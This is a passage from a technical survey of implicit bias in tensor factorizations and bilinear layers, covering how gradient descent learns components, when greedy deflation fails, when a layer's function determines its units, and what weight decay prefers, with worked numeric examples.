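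These fits are evidence about the data, not about implicit bias. Razin and colleagues set the rank by hand and trained with Adam. They also started the weights near one, because a product of 784 numbers near zero is too small for a computer to represent. The fitted tensors are very different from the tensor of a bilinear layer, which has order three regardless of the number of pixels, so the low rank of MNIST in this sense does not tell us how many hidden units a bilinear layer would need for it.

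### Other notions of rank

Matrix rank can be extended to tensors in several ways, each with its own kind of factorization. The bias towards low rank seems to appear in most of them. In his thesis, Razin extends the analysis to hierarchical tensor factorizations, which correspond to deep convolutional networks. Low rank then means that the network mainly captures interactions between nearby parts of the input, and he uses this to design a penalty that improves performance on tasks with long-range interactions. *Continuous Representation Methods, Theories, and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes later work by Hariz and colleagues on deep Tucker factorizations, in which all components share one set of vectors for each index. Gradient descent on these factorizations leads to a low multilinear rank, meaning that the resulting tensor has few independent directions per index.

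The most complete theorem for gradient descent with finite steps concerns tubal factorizations. *Implicit Regularization for Tubal Tensor Factorizations via Gradient Descent* (Karnik, Veselovska and colleagues, 2024) treats a three-way array as a matrix whose entries are short lists of numbers, called tubes. The product of two such matrices follows the usual rule, except that circular convolution replaces ordinary multiplication of entries. A Fourier transform along the tubes turns this product into several separate ordinary matrix products. The tubal rank is the number of nonzero singular tubes, which are the counterparts of singular values.

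Karnik and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small Gaussian weights can, with high probability, closely recover a tensor of low tubal rank r from measurements that are weighted sums of its entries. They assume that the measurements roughly preserve the norm of every tensor of low tubal rank (the restricted isometry property) and that the factorization is at least three times as wide as r. Smaller starting weights can make the error arbitrarily small, and the number of steps increases only logarithmically as those weights shrink. *The power of small initialization in noisy low-tubal-rank tensor recovery* (2026) continues this work for noisy measurements.

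For hidden units, however, the tubal results are closer to the matrix case than to the bilinear one. The logarithm is one sign of this, but the form of the factorization is more important. U ∗ Uᵀ is unchanged by a tubal analogue of rotation, so the argument from linear networks carries over, and the individual parts of U are as arbitrary as the hidden units of a linear network.

### The whole sequence of learning

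For CP factorizations, a theorem in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) covers more than the first component. It applies to gradient flow on the squared error over every entry of the target. The target is a tensor of order at least three, and it is a sum of components with strengths λ_i whose vectors are mutually perpendicular within each index. The starting weights are Gaussian with a standard deviation σ that goes to zero.

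While all units are tiny, they do not affect each other, and each one grows along every target component separately. Yarotsky and colleagues assign each pair of a unit and a target component an activation clock, which is the time at which the unit would become large in that direction if no other unit or component affected it. In the simplest case for order three, the unit's three vectors all have the same positive coordinate z along the target component, and the clock is 1/(λz), consistent with the waiting time from the growth law. They prove that learning proceeds through the pairs in order of their clocks, earliest first. A pair is skipped if its unit has already grown to fit another component or if another unit has already learned its component. Otherwise, the unit quickly grows to fit the component, and the loss drops by λ²/2, then stays flat until the next drop.

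Take two units, A and B, and a target with a strong component (λ = 2) and a weak one (λ = 1). Say that A starts with z = 0.011 along the strong component and 0.030 along the weak one, and that B starts with 0.012 and 0.020. The clocks are then

- A and the weak component: 33
- B and the strong component: 42
- A and the strong component: 45
- B and the weak component: 50

Unit A learns the weak component first, and B learns the strong one afterwards. The other two pairings never happen, because each unit has already learned a component. Starting from weights ten times smaller would multiply all four learning times by ten without changing their order. If the weights grew exponentially, as in the matrix case, the strong component would be learned first, at about t = 2.2, and the weak one at 3.5. Smaller initial weights would widen that gap. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form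 Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) proves the same strong-to-weak order for a general class of small initial weights.

For such targets, if there are at least as many hidden units as target components, training uses exactly one unit for each component and leaves the rest near zero. If there are fewer units than components, each unit learns one component, but these need not be the strongest ones. Chance plays a larger part than in matrix factorization because, however small the starting weights are, their random proportions decide which unit learns which component and in what order. In simulations by Yarotsky and colleagues with six units and four target components, the steps in the loss get sharper and closer to the predicted times as σ decreases. One of the four units that learned a component initially shrank before it grew.

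Their main application is modular addition, which means computing the remainder of x + y after division by p. The model is a bilinear layer whose value vectors act on one input and whose gate vectors act on the other, so each hidden unit multiplies a number that depends on x by a number that depends on y. If the weights can be complex numbers, the target splits into p perpendicular components of equal strength, one for each Fourier frequency, and the theorem applies directly. Because the strengths are equal, the layer learns the frequencies in a completely random order.

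With real-valued weights, which actual networks use, the frequencies combine in pairs into two-dimensional blocks. A block is not a sum of perpendicular components, so the theorem does not cover this case. Yarotsky and colleagues conjecture that the layer learns each block in several stages, with the stages of different blocks interleaved.

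## Do the learned components match the ones that built the target?

Razin and colleagues built a tensor from five components, and their thousand-component factorization reproduced it with five large ones. The learned components will match the target components if the target has only one factorization into five components, or if gradient descent reaches the target components even though others would fit equally well. The second condition depends largely on whether the target components are perpendicular.

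### Recovering a tensor without its components

In *Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied targets that are sums of r components, which need not be perpendicular. Each component is a multiple of u ⊗ … ⊗ u, with l copies of a vector u in d dimensions, where l is at least three. They proved that a modified form of gradient descent gets within any chosen distance ε of the target with probability at least 0.99 if the factorization has on the order of r^(2.5l) log(d/ε)/ε⁵ components. This number grows only logarithmically with d, whereas lazy training would need on the order of d^(l−1) components even when the target has only one.

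The theorem bounds the distance between the two tensors but does not cover individual components. For a third-order target with five components, r^(2.5l) alone is about 175,000, so a one-to-one match should not be expected. The proof shows that the learned vectors stay almost entirely within the subspace spanned by the target's vectors. Their directions within that subspace are not determined, much as with the hidden units of a linear network.

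One of the modifications redraws the smallest component at random at the start of each stage of training, because tensor factorizations of order three or more can have bad local minima. In the kind of example Wang and colleagues construct, all the learned components point along one axis, and turning any of them toward a missing direction raises the loss. However, one component can shrink to zero while another grows to replace it, without raising the loss. A random replacement for the shrunken component then has a fair chance of pointing in a useful direction.

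### How a small unit turns toward a target component

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition*, followed the components themselves. Their target is the fourth-order tensor

T* = Σ_i a_i e_i ⊗ e_i ⊗ e_i ⊗ e_i,

where the e_i are mutually perpendicular unit vectors and the strengths a_i are not negative. The loss compares every entry of the target with the model

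T = Σ_w (w ⊗ w ⊗ w ⊗ w)/|w|².

Each learned component, or unit, has a single vector w that appears four times in its contribution. Dividing by |w|² makes the size of the contribution |w|², which grows at a rate proportional to itself, like a singular value in matrix factorization. This removes the slow start of ordinary tensor factorizations.

While all the units are small, the remaining error T* − T is nearly equal to T*, and each unit moves as if it were alone. Let ŵ be w rescaled to length 1, and let w_i be its coordinate along e_i before rescaling. Gradient flow then gives

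(1/w_i²) dw_i²/dt ≈ 8 a_i ŵ_i² − 4 Σ_j a_j ŵ_j⁴.

The last term is the same for every coordinate, so the coordinate with the largest a_i ŵ_i² grows fastest in relative terms. Its lead then increases until w points almost exactly along that e_i. Ge and colleagues call this tensor power dynamics, after the tensor power method, an algorithm that repeatedly replaces each coordinate w_i with a_i w_i³ and rescales the result. Each step cubes the ratio of a_i w_i² between any two coordinates, so a ratio of 1.1 becomes 1.33 after one step, 2.4 after two and 13 after three.

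Once a unit points along e_i, its squared length grows at the relative rate 4a_i, so a unit of initial length δ takes time roughly log(1/δ)/(2a_i) to become large. Stronger target components are therefore fitted first, and after each one, the loss stays nearly flat until units along the next have grown. This resembles tensor deflation, which finds the best single component, subtracts it and repeats the search on the remainder. In the unnormalized factorizations that Yarotsky and colleagues studied, a weak component could be fitted first by chance. The order of fitting depends on the parameterization, but for perpendicular targets both theories predict the same set of directions.

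### Two runs that reach the same directions

Suppose the target has two components, with a_1 = 0.6 and a_2 = 0.4, and the units lie in the plane of e_1 and e_2. A unit turns toward e_1 if 0.6 ŵ_1² exceeds 0.4 ŵ_2², meaning it starts within 50.8 degrees of e_1. Otherwise it turns toward e_2. The table follows two runs with three units each. All units start with the same extremely small length, so they finish turning long before any of them becomes large.

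| Run | Unit | Starting angle from e_1 | 0.6 ŵ_1² | 0.4 ŵ_2² | Final direction | Final squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20° | 0.53 | 0.05 | e_1 | 0.50 |
| First | 2 | 48° | 0.27 | 0.22 | e_1 | 0.10 |
| First | 3 | 70° | 0.07 | 0.35 | e_2 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1 | 75° | 0.04 | 0.37 | e_2 | 0.23 |
| Second | 2 | 60° | 0.15 | 0.30 | e_2 | 0.17 |
| Second | 3 | 30° | 0.45 | 0.10 | e_1 | 0.60 |

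Both runs end with the directions e_1 and e_2, with total strengths of 0.6 and 0.4. They differ in which units point in each direction and how those units divide its strength. Unit 2 of the first run starts closer to e_2 but moves to e_1 because the first target component is stronger. Merging units that share a direction gives the two runs identical sets of units, up to order.

This works only if at least one unit starts in the right region for each target component. With two units at random angles, both end up on the same target component in about half of all runs. The other component then stays unlearned because turning either unit toward it would at first raise the loss. With ten units, this happens in about one run in 300. Wang and colleagues mention more generally that gradient descent tends to get stuck when a factorization has no more components than the target, even if the target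 components are perpendicular.

Units share directions because of the normalization. Squared lengths grow exponentially, so two units that have turned the same way keep a fixed ratio, about 4.8 to 1 in the first run, however small their starting length. In an ordinary tensor factorization, the leading unit becomes large while the others are still tiny and have not converged to a direction. This is why the theorem by Yarotsky and colleagues has only one unit per target component.

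### The experiment and the theorem

Ge and colleagues tested the process with five target components in ten dimensions, each 1.2 times as strong as the next. The model had 50 units with a starting length of 10⁻¹⁵. They ran plain gradient descent for 2,000 steps from five different initializations. The model fitted the target components one by one from the strongest to the weakest, and the loss fell in steps. (When target components have similar strengths, the model may find them simultaneously.)

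Their theorem applies to a slightly different procedure, with two changes to gradient flow:

- The loss includes a small penalty, λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights.
- Training runs in epochs of increasing length. In the middle of each epoch, the algorithm replaces every unit shorter than a certain threshold with a new random vector of tiny length.

With these changes, they prove that a number of units polynomial in the dimension d is enough to bring the distance ‖T − T*‖ below ε within about log(d/ε) epochs. The result holds for any ε that is not exponentially small in d, and the probability of failure shrinks as d grows.

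Like the theorem of Wang and colleagues, this statement concerns only the tensor. The result about components is in the induction that proves the statement. At every stage, each unit either is shorter than the threshold or points almost exactly along one of the e_k. For every e_k that the algorithm should have found by then, the squared lengths of the units along it add up to a_k or fall short by at most about λ. Several units may point along the same e_k, but apart from these duplicates and the negligible short units, the learned components are the target components.

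The weight penalty keeps units from drifting away from their direction once they have reached it. Suppose that a long unit and a much shorter one both lie close to e_k but on opposite sides of it. Gradient flow turns the shorter one further away because this brings their combined contribution closer to the target, even though it makes the shorter unit a worse match. The penalty ensures that some error always remains along e_k, and this error pulls such units back. A weight penalty can also favor some factorizations of a function over others, so it can itself affect which units are learned.

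The reinitialization makes later epochs easier to analyze. As training goes on, the directions of the remaining small units come to depend on everything the model has learned, and new random vectors remove most of this dependence. Ge and colleagues say that their changes do not alter the algorithm's behavior in practice, and their experiment, which used neither change, supports this. Still, the proof does not cover plain gradient flow. *Behind the Scenes of Gradient Descent* (2022) gives a convergence guarantee for gradient descent on perpendicular targets and finds that the strengths emerge one after another, but the two conditions behind its general method fail for random starting weights.

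The theorem comes about as close as any result to proving that training selects particular units. Its setting is quite different from a bilinear layer, whose units each have three separate vectors, although Ge and colleagues say that their results extend easily to tensors of order three and above. The requirement that the vectors be mutually perpendicular is a more serious restriction, because at most d vectors in d dimensions can meet it, and MLP layers usually have several times as many hidden units as inputs.

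### When the target components are not perpendicular

Consider a bilinear layer with two inputs and two outputs,

y_1 = 3x1² + 2x1x2 + x2² and y_2 = x1² + 2x1x2 + 3x2².

Its tensor is symmetric in all three indices and has the two target components

3.27 a ⊗ a ⊗ a and 3.27 b ⊗ b ⊗ b,

where a and b are unit vectors at 15 and 75 degrees from the x1 axis. The tensor is an example from Stegeman and Comon (2009), in *Subtracting a best rank-1 approximation may increase tensor rank*. Suppose that gradient flow fits this tensor, starting from tiny units whose three vectors are equal.

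A small unit turns in whatever direction increases γ, its fit with the remaining error. For a unit at an angle θ from the 45-degree line, γ is

3.27 (cos³(θ − 30°) + cos³(θ + 30°)) = 4.24 cos θ.

This has a single peak at 45 degrees, midway between the target components at 15 and 75 degrees. So small units turn toward 45 degrees from every starting angle except the exact opposite direction, and none settles at either target component. 45 degrees is also the best direction for a single unit. A unit there can remove 75 percent of the target's squared norm, while a unit along either target component can remove at most 56 percent.

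In *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (2024), Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu analyze how close target directions have to be for this to happen. Their target function is a sum of k neurons, σ*(v_j·x), with random Gaussian inputs. They train each model neuron to correlate with the whole target. The neurons therefore do not affect each other, and the model never subtracts what it has already learned, so their analysis corresponds to the stage when all units are small. If the v_j are perpendicular, each neuron converges to the nearest v_j, and about k log k neurons are enough to find them all with high probability.

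They then suppose that every pair of target vectors has the same dot product β ≥ 0. The average of the target vectors is always a stationary point. Below the threshold

β_c = c/(c + k)

it is a saddle, which neurons can leave, and above the threshold it is a minimum, which attracts them. The constant c depends on the activation functions. For a purely third-order target it works out to 1, so with two target vectors the threshold is 1/3, or an angle of about 70 degrees. The vectors a and b are only 60 degrees apart. With ten target vectors the threshold falls to 1/11, and the average attracts neurons even if the target vectors are 84 degrees apart. In simulations by Şimşek and colleagues, a modest surplus of neurons was enough to learn all the target vectors when these were nearly perpendicular, but training failed when they were too close.

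This threshold applies to vectors that all lean toward a common direction. Vectors drawn at random have dot products of both signs, and their components overlap very little in a high-order tensor. In the main experiment by Razin and colleagues, the target vectors had ten dimensions, and the cosine between two of them was typically about 0.3 in absolute value. The overlap between two components is the product of four such cosines, or about 0.01. The target's five components were therefore nearly perpendicular, so the five learned components may well have been close to them.

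### Why subtracting the best component can make things worse

For matrices, subtracting the best rank-one approximation always lowers the rank by one. If we subtract the best unit at 45 degrees from the layer above, the remaining outputs are

½(3x1² − 2x1x2 − x2²) and ½(−x1² − 2x1x2 + 3x2²).

The original tensor had rank two, but this remainder has rank three, so finding one component has made the rest of the task harder. Stegeman and Comon proved that subtracting a best rank-one approximation from almost any rank-two tensor with two entries per index leaves a tensor of rank three. They proved this for tensors with no symmetry and for fully symmetric ones, and state that a similar result can be proven when only two of the indices are symmetric, as in the symmetrized tensor of a bilinear layer. The exceptions include tensors with perpendicular components, for which subtraction removes one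 component and leaves the other intact.

Larger tensors generally have the same problem. According to *Hotelling Deflation on Large Symmetric Spiked Tensors* (2023), which studies low-rank tensors with added noise, the best rank-one approximation is usually not a component of the CP factorization.

Ribot, Horobet and colleagues (2024) show in *Decomposing tensors via rank-one approximations* that repeatedly subtracting a best rank-one approximation from any tensor shrinks the remainder to zero. But the number of terms can exceed the tensor rank, and the result can depend on the order of subtraction. They also show that order is irrelevant, in the sense that each component remains a stationary point of the rank-one approximation problem whichever of the others have already been subtracted, exactly when every two components are perpendicular in at least two of their vectors. Two hidden units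 would meet this condition if, for example, their output vectors were perpendicular to each other and so were their gate vectors.

Ribot and colleagues' condition is weaker than the full perpendicularity that Ge and colleagues assume. A 10×10×10 tensor can have up to 100 components that satisfy the weaker condition, but only ten that are perpendicular in all three vectors. The two conditions are the same for symmetric components, so using Ribot and colleagues' condition does not help with the example above.

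A greedy procedure that froze each unit after fitting it would therefore keep the unit at 45 degrees and add other units to correct for it. The result would approximate the function as closely as desired without containing either target component.

### Units that split

Gradient descent keeps adjusting its units after fitting them, and the Greedy Low-Rank Learning of Li and colleagues retrains all its terms after each addition. A unit that points in the wrong direction can therefore still move to a better one.

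Ge and colleagues tested this on a 10×10×10×10 target of rank five whose components were not perpendicular. They first ran the greedy procedure, adding five units one at a time. The loss dropped sharply after each addition and ended at zero. They then trained 50 units from a starting length of 10⁻⁶⁰ and measured how close the model came to the tensors where the greedy procedure had paused. The model agreed with the greedy procedure while it learned its first direction. From about step 450 until it reached the full target at about step 800, the model was far from all the tensors where the greedy procedure had paused.

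This seems to happen because large units split. At the second drop in the loss, some of the units that were already large grew further, instead of small ones taking over. Two of these units pointed in the same direction at step 400, with a correlation of 1, but by step 550 their correlation was 0.48. The pattern was almost the same with 1,000 units and a smaller starting length of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Ge and colleagues report this for a single target and call it an observation that suggests a different kind of dynamics. They measured distances between tensors, so the experiment does not establish whether the final units were the target components.

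The two-output layer shows how splitting one unit into two can lower the loss. Suppose two units at 45 degrees share the strength of the best single unit. If one turns slightly clockwise and the other equally far counterclockwise, their changes cancel to first order. The remaining second-order change has exactly the form of the missing part of the target, so the loss falls. The units can keep separating until they reach 15 and 75 degrees, where the error is zero. In this case, training learns a unit that matches neither target component before it reaches the correct pair.

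With three units the outcome is less certain. The same two outputs are also

y_1 = 2x1² + (x1 + x2)² and y_2 = 2x2² + (x1 + x2)²,

which is a layer with units at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. It has zero error and contains neither target component. There is a continuous family of such three-unit solutions, and gradient flow can end at one of them. For example, if one unit starts exactly on the 45-degree line and the other two mirror each other on either side of it, the first stays on the line by symmetry while the others move apart. More generally, when three units separate from a common direction under the normalization that Ge and colleagues use, their small angles from that direction at first all grow by the same factor. The proportions between the angles come from the random starting weights, and they affect where the units end up.

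## Does a bilinear layer's function determine its units?

The layer with target components at 15 and 75 degrees computes the same function as a layer with units at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, so we cannot tell from zero error which layer training has found. Other functions do determine their units. Whether a bilinear layer's function does depends largely on the number of outputs, and on the fact that the value and gate projections take the same input.

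### One input, read twice

Unit h multiplies w_h·x by v_h·x, so the matrix w_h ⊗ v_h always acts on two copies of x. Pearce and colleagues split such a matrix into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, which contributes zero for every x. The unit's effect on the output therefore depends only on its output vector and the symmetric matrix

S_h = ½(w_h ⊗ v_h + v_h ⊗ w_h).

The sum of p_h ⊗ S_h over all units is the symmetrized tensor, the average of the layer tensor and its swapped copy. The symmetrized tensor alone determines the layer's function, and therefore the loss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive this result from polarization, a one-to-one correspondence between symmetric arrays and polynomials.

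Each S_h has at most two nonzero eigenvalues,

½(w_h·v_h + |w_h||v_h|) and ½(w_h·v_h − |w_h||v_h|).

The first is never negative and the second is never positive. A unit therefore computes plus or minus a square if w_h and v_h are parallel, and a difference of two squares otherwise. Conversely, one unit can compute any difference λ(a·x)² − μ(b·x)² with positive λ and μ, because it factors into (√λ a·x + √μ b·x)(√λ a·x − √μ b·x). No single unit can compute x1² + x2², because it has two positive eigenvalues.

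A product of two linear functions determines its factors up to order and scaling, so each term p_h ⊗ S_h determines its unit up to order and scaling. The function therefore determines the units exactly when the symmetrized tensor can be written as a sum of such terms in only one way.

### Kruskal's condition

The best-known uniqueness theorem is about ordinary CP factorizations, with three unrelated vectors per component. It uses the k-rank of a set of vectors, which is the largest number k such that every k of them are linearly independent. Write k_P, k_W and k_V for the k-ranks of the output, value and gate vectors of R components. Kruskal's theorem, as Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, state it, is that if

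R ≤ (k_P + k_W + k_V − 2)/2,

then the tensor has rank R and only one factorization into R components. Matrices have nothing comparable, since every matrix of rank two or more has infinitely many factorizations.

In 512 dimensions no k-rank can exceed 512, so the condition covers at most (3 · 512 − 2)/2 = 767 components, fewer than the 2,048 hidden units that an MLP layer with 512 inputs and outputs usually has. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) points out. For an n×n×n tensor, *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2014) cites a bound of about n³/(3n − 2) − n components, which is 86,983 for n = 512. This bound is generic, meaning that it holds for all vectors except a set of measure zero, so it holds with probability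 one for random vectors but may fail for a particular tensor.

None of these results automatically applies to the symmetrized tensor. They show that a given layer tensor has only one factorization, but many different layer tensors compute the same function. Generic results have a further gap, because symmetric matrices have measure zero among all matrices and so could all be exceptions.

Domanov and De Lathauwer also treat tensors whose components all have w = v, which correspond to bilinear layers whose units are all squares. Their bounds cover up to 991 such units in 512 dimensions. However, they compare a set of squares only with other sets of squares, while a bilinear layer can also use products. The two-output example below shows that this difference matters.

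### One output

The examples that follow, and the calculations about them, are original and do not come from the literature.

With a single output, the function x1² + x2² equals

(cos θ x1 + sin θ x2)² + (−sin θ x1 + cos θ x2)²

for every angle θ. All these pairs of squares fit any data equally well, and every unit in them has component norm 1, so neither the loss nor a penalty on the size of the weights can distinguish them. If the inputs are spread equally in all directions and the starting weights are Gaussian, the argument from linear networks applies again, now to rotations of the value and gate vectors, and every angle is as likely as any other.

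More inputs do not remove the ambiguity. Take the function

4x1² + x2² − 4x3² − x4².

Two units can compute 4x1² + x2² − 4x3² − x4² as 4x1² − 4x3² and x2² − x4², or as 4x1² − x4² and x2² − 4x3². Each unit is a difference of two squares, and with one output the function doesn't determine which squares belong to the same unit. Massarenti and Mella (2022), in *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties*, prove more generally that if the allowed terms are sums of simpler terms, a typical sum of two or more allowed terms can be written in several ways. This is because the simpler terms can be regrouped.

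A second output makes regrouping harder, since both squares in a unit share one output vector. Two squares can form a unit only if they affect all the outputs in the same proportions but with opposite signs.

### Two outputs

Consider the layer

y_1 = x1² + x2² and y_2 = x1² − x2².

The layer can use the squares x1² and x2² as its units. The first enters both outputs with weight 1, so its output vector is (1, 1). The second enters them with weights 1 and −1, so its output vector is (1, −1).

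It can also use the two products

x1² − x2² = (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) and x1² − 4x2² = (x1 + 2x2)(x1 − 2x2).

The first product already equals y_2. For y_1 we need numbers a and b with

a(x1² − x2²) + b(x1² − 4x2²) = x1² + x2².

Comparing the coefficients of x1² gives a + b = 1, and comparing those of x2² gives −a − 4b = 1, so a = 5/3 and b = −2/3. The output vectors are therefore (5/3, 1) for the first product and (−2/3, 0) for the second.

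Both layers satisfy Kruskal's condition. In each, the two output vectors are linearly independent, as are the two value vectors and the two gate vectors, so all three k-ranks are 2. The condition then allows up to (2 + 2 + 2 − 2)/2 = 2 units, which is the number each layer has. Each layer tensor therefore has only one factorization into two components. The two tensors differ off the diagonal, where the tensor for the squares has zeros and the tensor for the products has −1/3 and 1/3 for the first output and −1 and 1 for the second. Each of these pairs cancels when both projections are applied to the same x.

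The products 1 and 4 are one choice among many. Two units of the form x1² − s x2² and x1² − t x2² can compute both outputs for any distinct nonnegative s and t. The squares are the limiting case in which s is 0 and t goes to infinity. Only the squares have w = v in both units, so a theorem restricted to squares would give a unique answer but exclude this family.

### With many outputs, the function usually fixes the units

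Counting parameters predicts the size of this family. In a layer with d inputs and m outputs, each unit's three vectors have m + 2d entries, and rescaling removes two, which leaves m + 2d − 2 free numbers. The symmetrized tensor has m · d(d + 1)/2 independent entries. With two inputs and two outputs, two units have eight free numbers but only six entries to match, so two numbers, s and t, are undetermined. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (Yang, 2013) gives the corresponding rule for sums of terms that each combine a vector with a matrix of fixed rank. A tensor written as such a sum has infinitely many decompositions if the sum has more parameters than the tensor has entries.

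Larger layers have far more entries to match. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, set out a condition like Kruskal's for terms of the form vector ⊗ matrix. For matrices of rank two, as in a product unit, it requires the output vectors of all R units to be linearly independent. It also requires that the value and gate vectors of any k units be linearly independent of one another, with

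R + 2k ≥ 2R + 2.

The condition applies to symmetric matrices and can in principle be checked for a particular layer. It does not cover squares, because their value and gate vectors are parallel. In 512 dimensions, k can be at most 256 because each unit has two input vectors, so the condition allows up to 510 units. That is only a quarter of the usual width, but a layer could still meet the condition if training has left most of its units at exactly zero.

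Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023) prove a much more general theorem in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*. They consider sums of terms from a set that stays the same under changes of coordinates, and show that, up to a certain number of terms, such sums have as many degrees of freedom as counting parameters suggests. Massarenti and Mella's main theorem then implies uniqueness, provided that moving along the set of allowed terms always changes the directions in which a term can vary. This condition holds with two or more outputs but fails with one, because the directions in which a unit (w·x)(v·x) can vary depend only on the plane that contains w and v, not on where the two vectors lie within it.

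The terms p ⊗ S of a bilinear layer form such a set. Neither paper discusses bilinear layers, so the following numbers are inferred from their theorems. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, each unit has 1,534 free parameters and the symmetrized tensor has 67,239,936 entries. For almost all weights, the function then determines the units of any layer with up to about 42,000 units, roughly twenty times the usual width. Above 43,833 units, infinitely many sets of units give the same function.

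The number of outputs makes a large difference. A layer with 512 inputs but only ten outputs, one for each digit in an image classifier, has 1,313,280 entries to match and 1,032 free numbers per unit. The theorem then guarantees that the units are unique only up to 239 units. Above 1,272, infinitely many sets of units again compute the same function, so the function of such a layer with 2,048 units could not determine them.

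So for randomly chosen weights in a layer of ordinary transformer size, the function alone would determine the units. Trained weights may be exceptions. For example, if two units have parallel output vectors, they can exchange squares as in the one-output case, no matter how many outputs the layer has. Training could well produce such units if several input patterns need to have the same effect.

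Exact uniqueness can also be of little practical value. Chiantini and colleagues note that if a tensor has several factorizations, a typical tiny change to it leaves only one. But the earlier alternatives still fit the changed tensor closely. Suppose the outputs are x1² + x2² and 0.001(x1² − x2²). Among pairs of squares, only x1² and x2² reproduce both outputs exactly, but a pair rotated by 45 degrees can reproduce the first exactly and miss only the tiny second one. With noisy data, or training that stops at a small positive loss, the two pairs would be practically indistinguishable.

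The ambiguity seems to come partly from the function's low degree. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) proves that, in networks without biases whose activation is a generic polynomial of high enough degree, the function determines all the neurons up to their order. The only exceptions are networks in which some neurons are inactive or duplicate one another's incoming weights. Squares and products have degree two, which leaves many more ways to compute the same function with different units.

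### What weight decay prefers

Weight decay is one way to favor weights with a small sum of squares. It shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, which in plain gradient descent is equivalent to adding to the loss a penalty proportional to that sum.

The smallest possible sum for one unit follows from its component norm c = |p||w||v|. The average of three positive numbers is at least the cube root of their product, so

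|p|² + |w|² + |v|² ≥ 3(|p|²|w|²|v|²)^(1/3) = 3c^(2/3),

with equality when the unit is balanced. A whole layer can be compared by its score, the sum of c^(2/3) over its units. Three times the score is the smallest sum of squares that the layer can have without changing any unit's contribution.

The absolute values of the eigenvalues of S_h add up to |w_h||v_h|, which is 1 for x1², 2 for x1² − x2² and 5 for x1² − 4x2². Multiplying this sum by the length of the output vector gives the component norm c. The table compares several layers that all compute x1² + x2² and x1² − x2².

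| Units | Output vectors | Component norms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1² and x2² | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1.41 and 1.41 | 2.52 |
| x1² and x1² − 4x2² | (5/4, 3/4) and (−1/4, 1/4) | 1.46 and 1.77 | 2.75 |
| x1² − x2² and x1² − 4x2² | (5/3, 1) and (−2/3, 0) | 3.89 and 3.33 | 4.70 |
| x1² and x2², each split into two equal copies | (1/2, 1/2) twice and (1/2, −1/2) twice | 0.71, four times | 3.17 |
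| x1² and x2² for y_1 only, x1² − x2² for y_2 only | (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 and 2 | 3.59 |

Weight decay would strongly favor the two squares over the two products, because the products have to be large and partly cancel to produce x1² + x2². The last row, which gives each output its own units, also has a larger weight penalty than using the same two squares for both outputs. When x1² − x2² was the only output, however, the single product had a smaller penalty than the two squares, so the units that minimize the penalty for one output may differ from those that minimize it for the whole layer.

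In the family x1² − s x2² and x1² − t x2², with t larger than s, both component norms fall whenever s decreases or t increases. A layer that has learned the two products could therefore reduce its weights continuously, without ever increasing its error, until its units are almost exactly the two squares. These comparisons cover only particular layers, so they do not prove that the two squares have the smallest norms of all the layers that compute the function, including those with many more units.

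Splitting a unit always costs more. Two equal copies with component norm c/2 have a combined score of

2(c/2)^(2/3) = 2^(1/3) c^(2/3) ≈ 1.26 c^(2/3),

an increase of 26 percent. Even splitting off a tenth of a unit raises its score by 15 percent. In a matrix factorization, the smallest sum of squares for a unit is 2c, with c = |p||w|. Two copies with half the norm cost c each, so splitting is free. This is one reason why weight decay cannot concentrate a linear network's function in a few hidden units. Splitting is also free in the normalized factorization that Ge and colleagues studied, where a unit's contribution is proportional to its squared length, so their weight penalty does not favor merging units that share a direction.

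Weight decay doesn't always distinguish between different ways to write the same function. All the rotated pairs of squares for x1² + x2² have a score of exactly 2. But in the example with four inputs, pairing 4x1² with 4x3² gives a score of 5.59, while pairing 4x1² with x4² gives 5.85, so the penalty distinguishes between these two ways to group the same squares.

### Without the penalty

Weight decay is an explicit penalty, so a preference it creates is not an implicit bias. Gradient flow without weight decay is not known to minimize the score. Starting near zero makes the large units nearly balanced, so the sum of squares is close to three times the score. This holds for whichever units training has reached, so it does not favor layers with low scores.

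In the example with units at different angles, the target components at 15 and 75 degrees have a score of 4.40, and the units at 0, 45 and 90 degrees have a score of 5.17. Gradient flow without a penalty can end at either layer, but weight decay would add a pull away from the three-unit layer. We also can't assume that gradient flow finds small weights in general, since in Razin and Cohen's matrix completion example it makes every norm grow without limit.

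In the example with outputs x1² + x2² and x1² − x2², gradient flow may still learn the squares x1² and x2². Their output vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, and so are their input vectors. The theorem by Yarotsky and colleagues implies that training from vanishingly small Gaussian weights learns exactly these two components if the loss compares every entry of the layer tensor with this target. A bilinear layer's loss compares only symmetrized tensors, so the theorem does not strictly apply. The theorem relies on the components being perpendicular, not on their low score.

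The same gap exists for other networks. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) call it largely an open question when training converges to the minimum-norm solutions that theorists have characterized. They close part of the gap for two-layer networks with the activation function max(z, 0). They assume an extremely wide network, weight decay and random noise in each training step. As the noise goes to zero, the input weights and biases collapse onto at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a linear boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups. Their proof includes weight decay from the start. It bounds the number of directions but doesn't show that different layers with the same function would lead to the same directions.

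## Do the theorems survive ordinary training and nonlinear gates?

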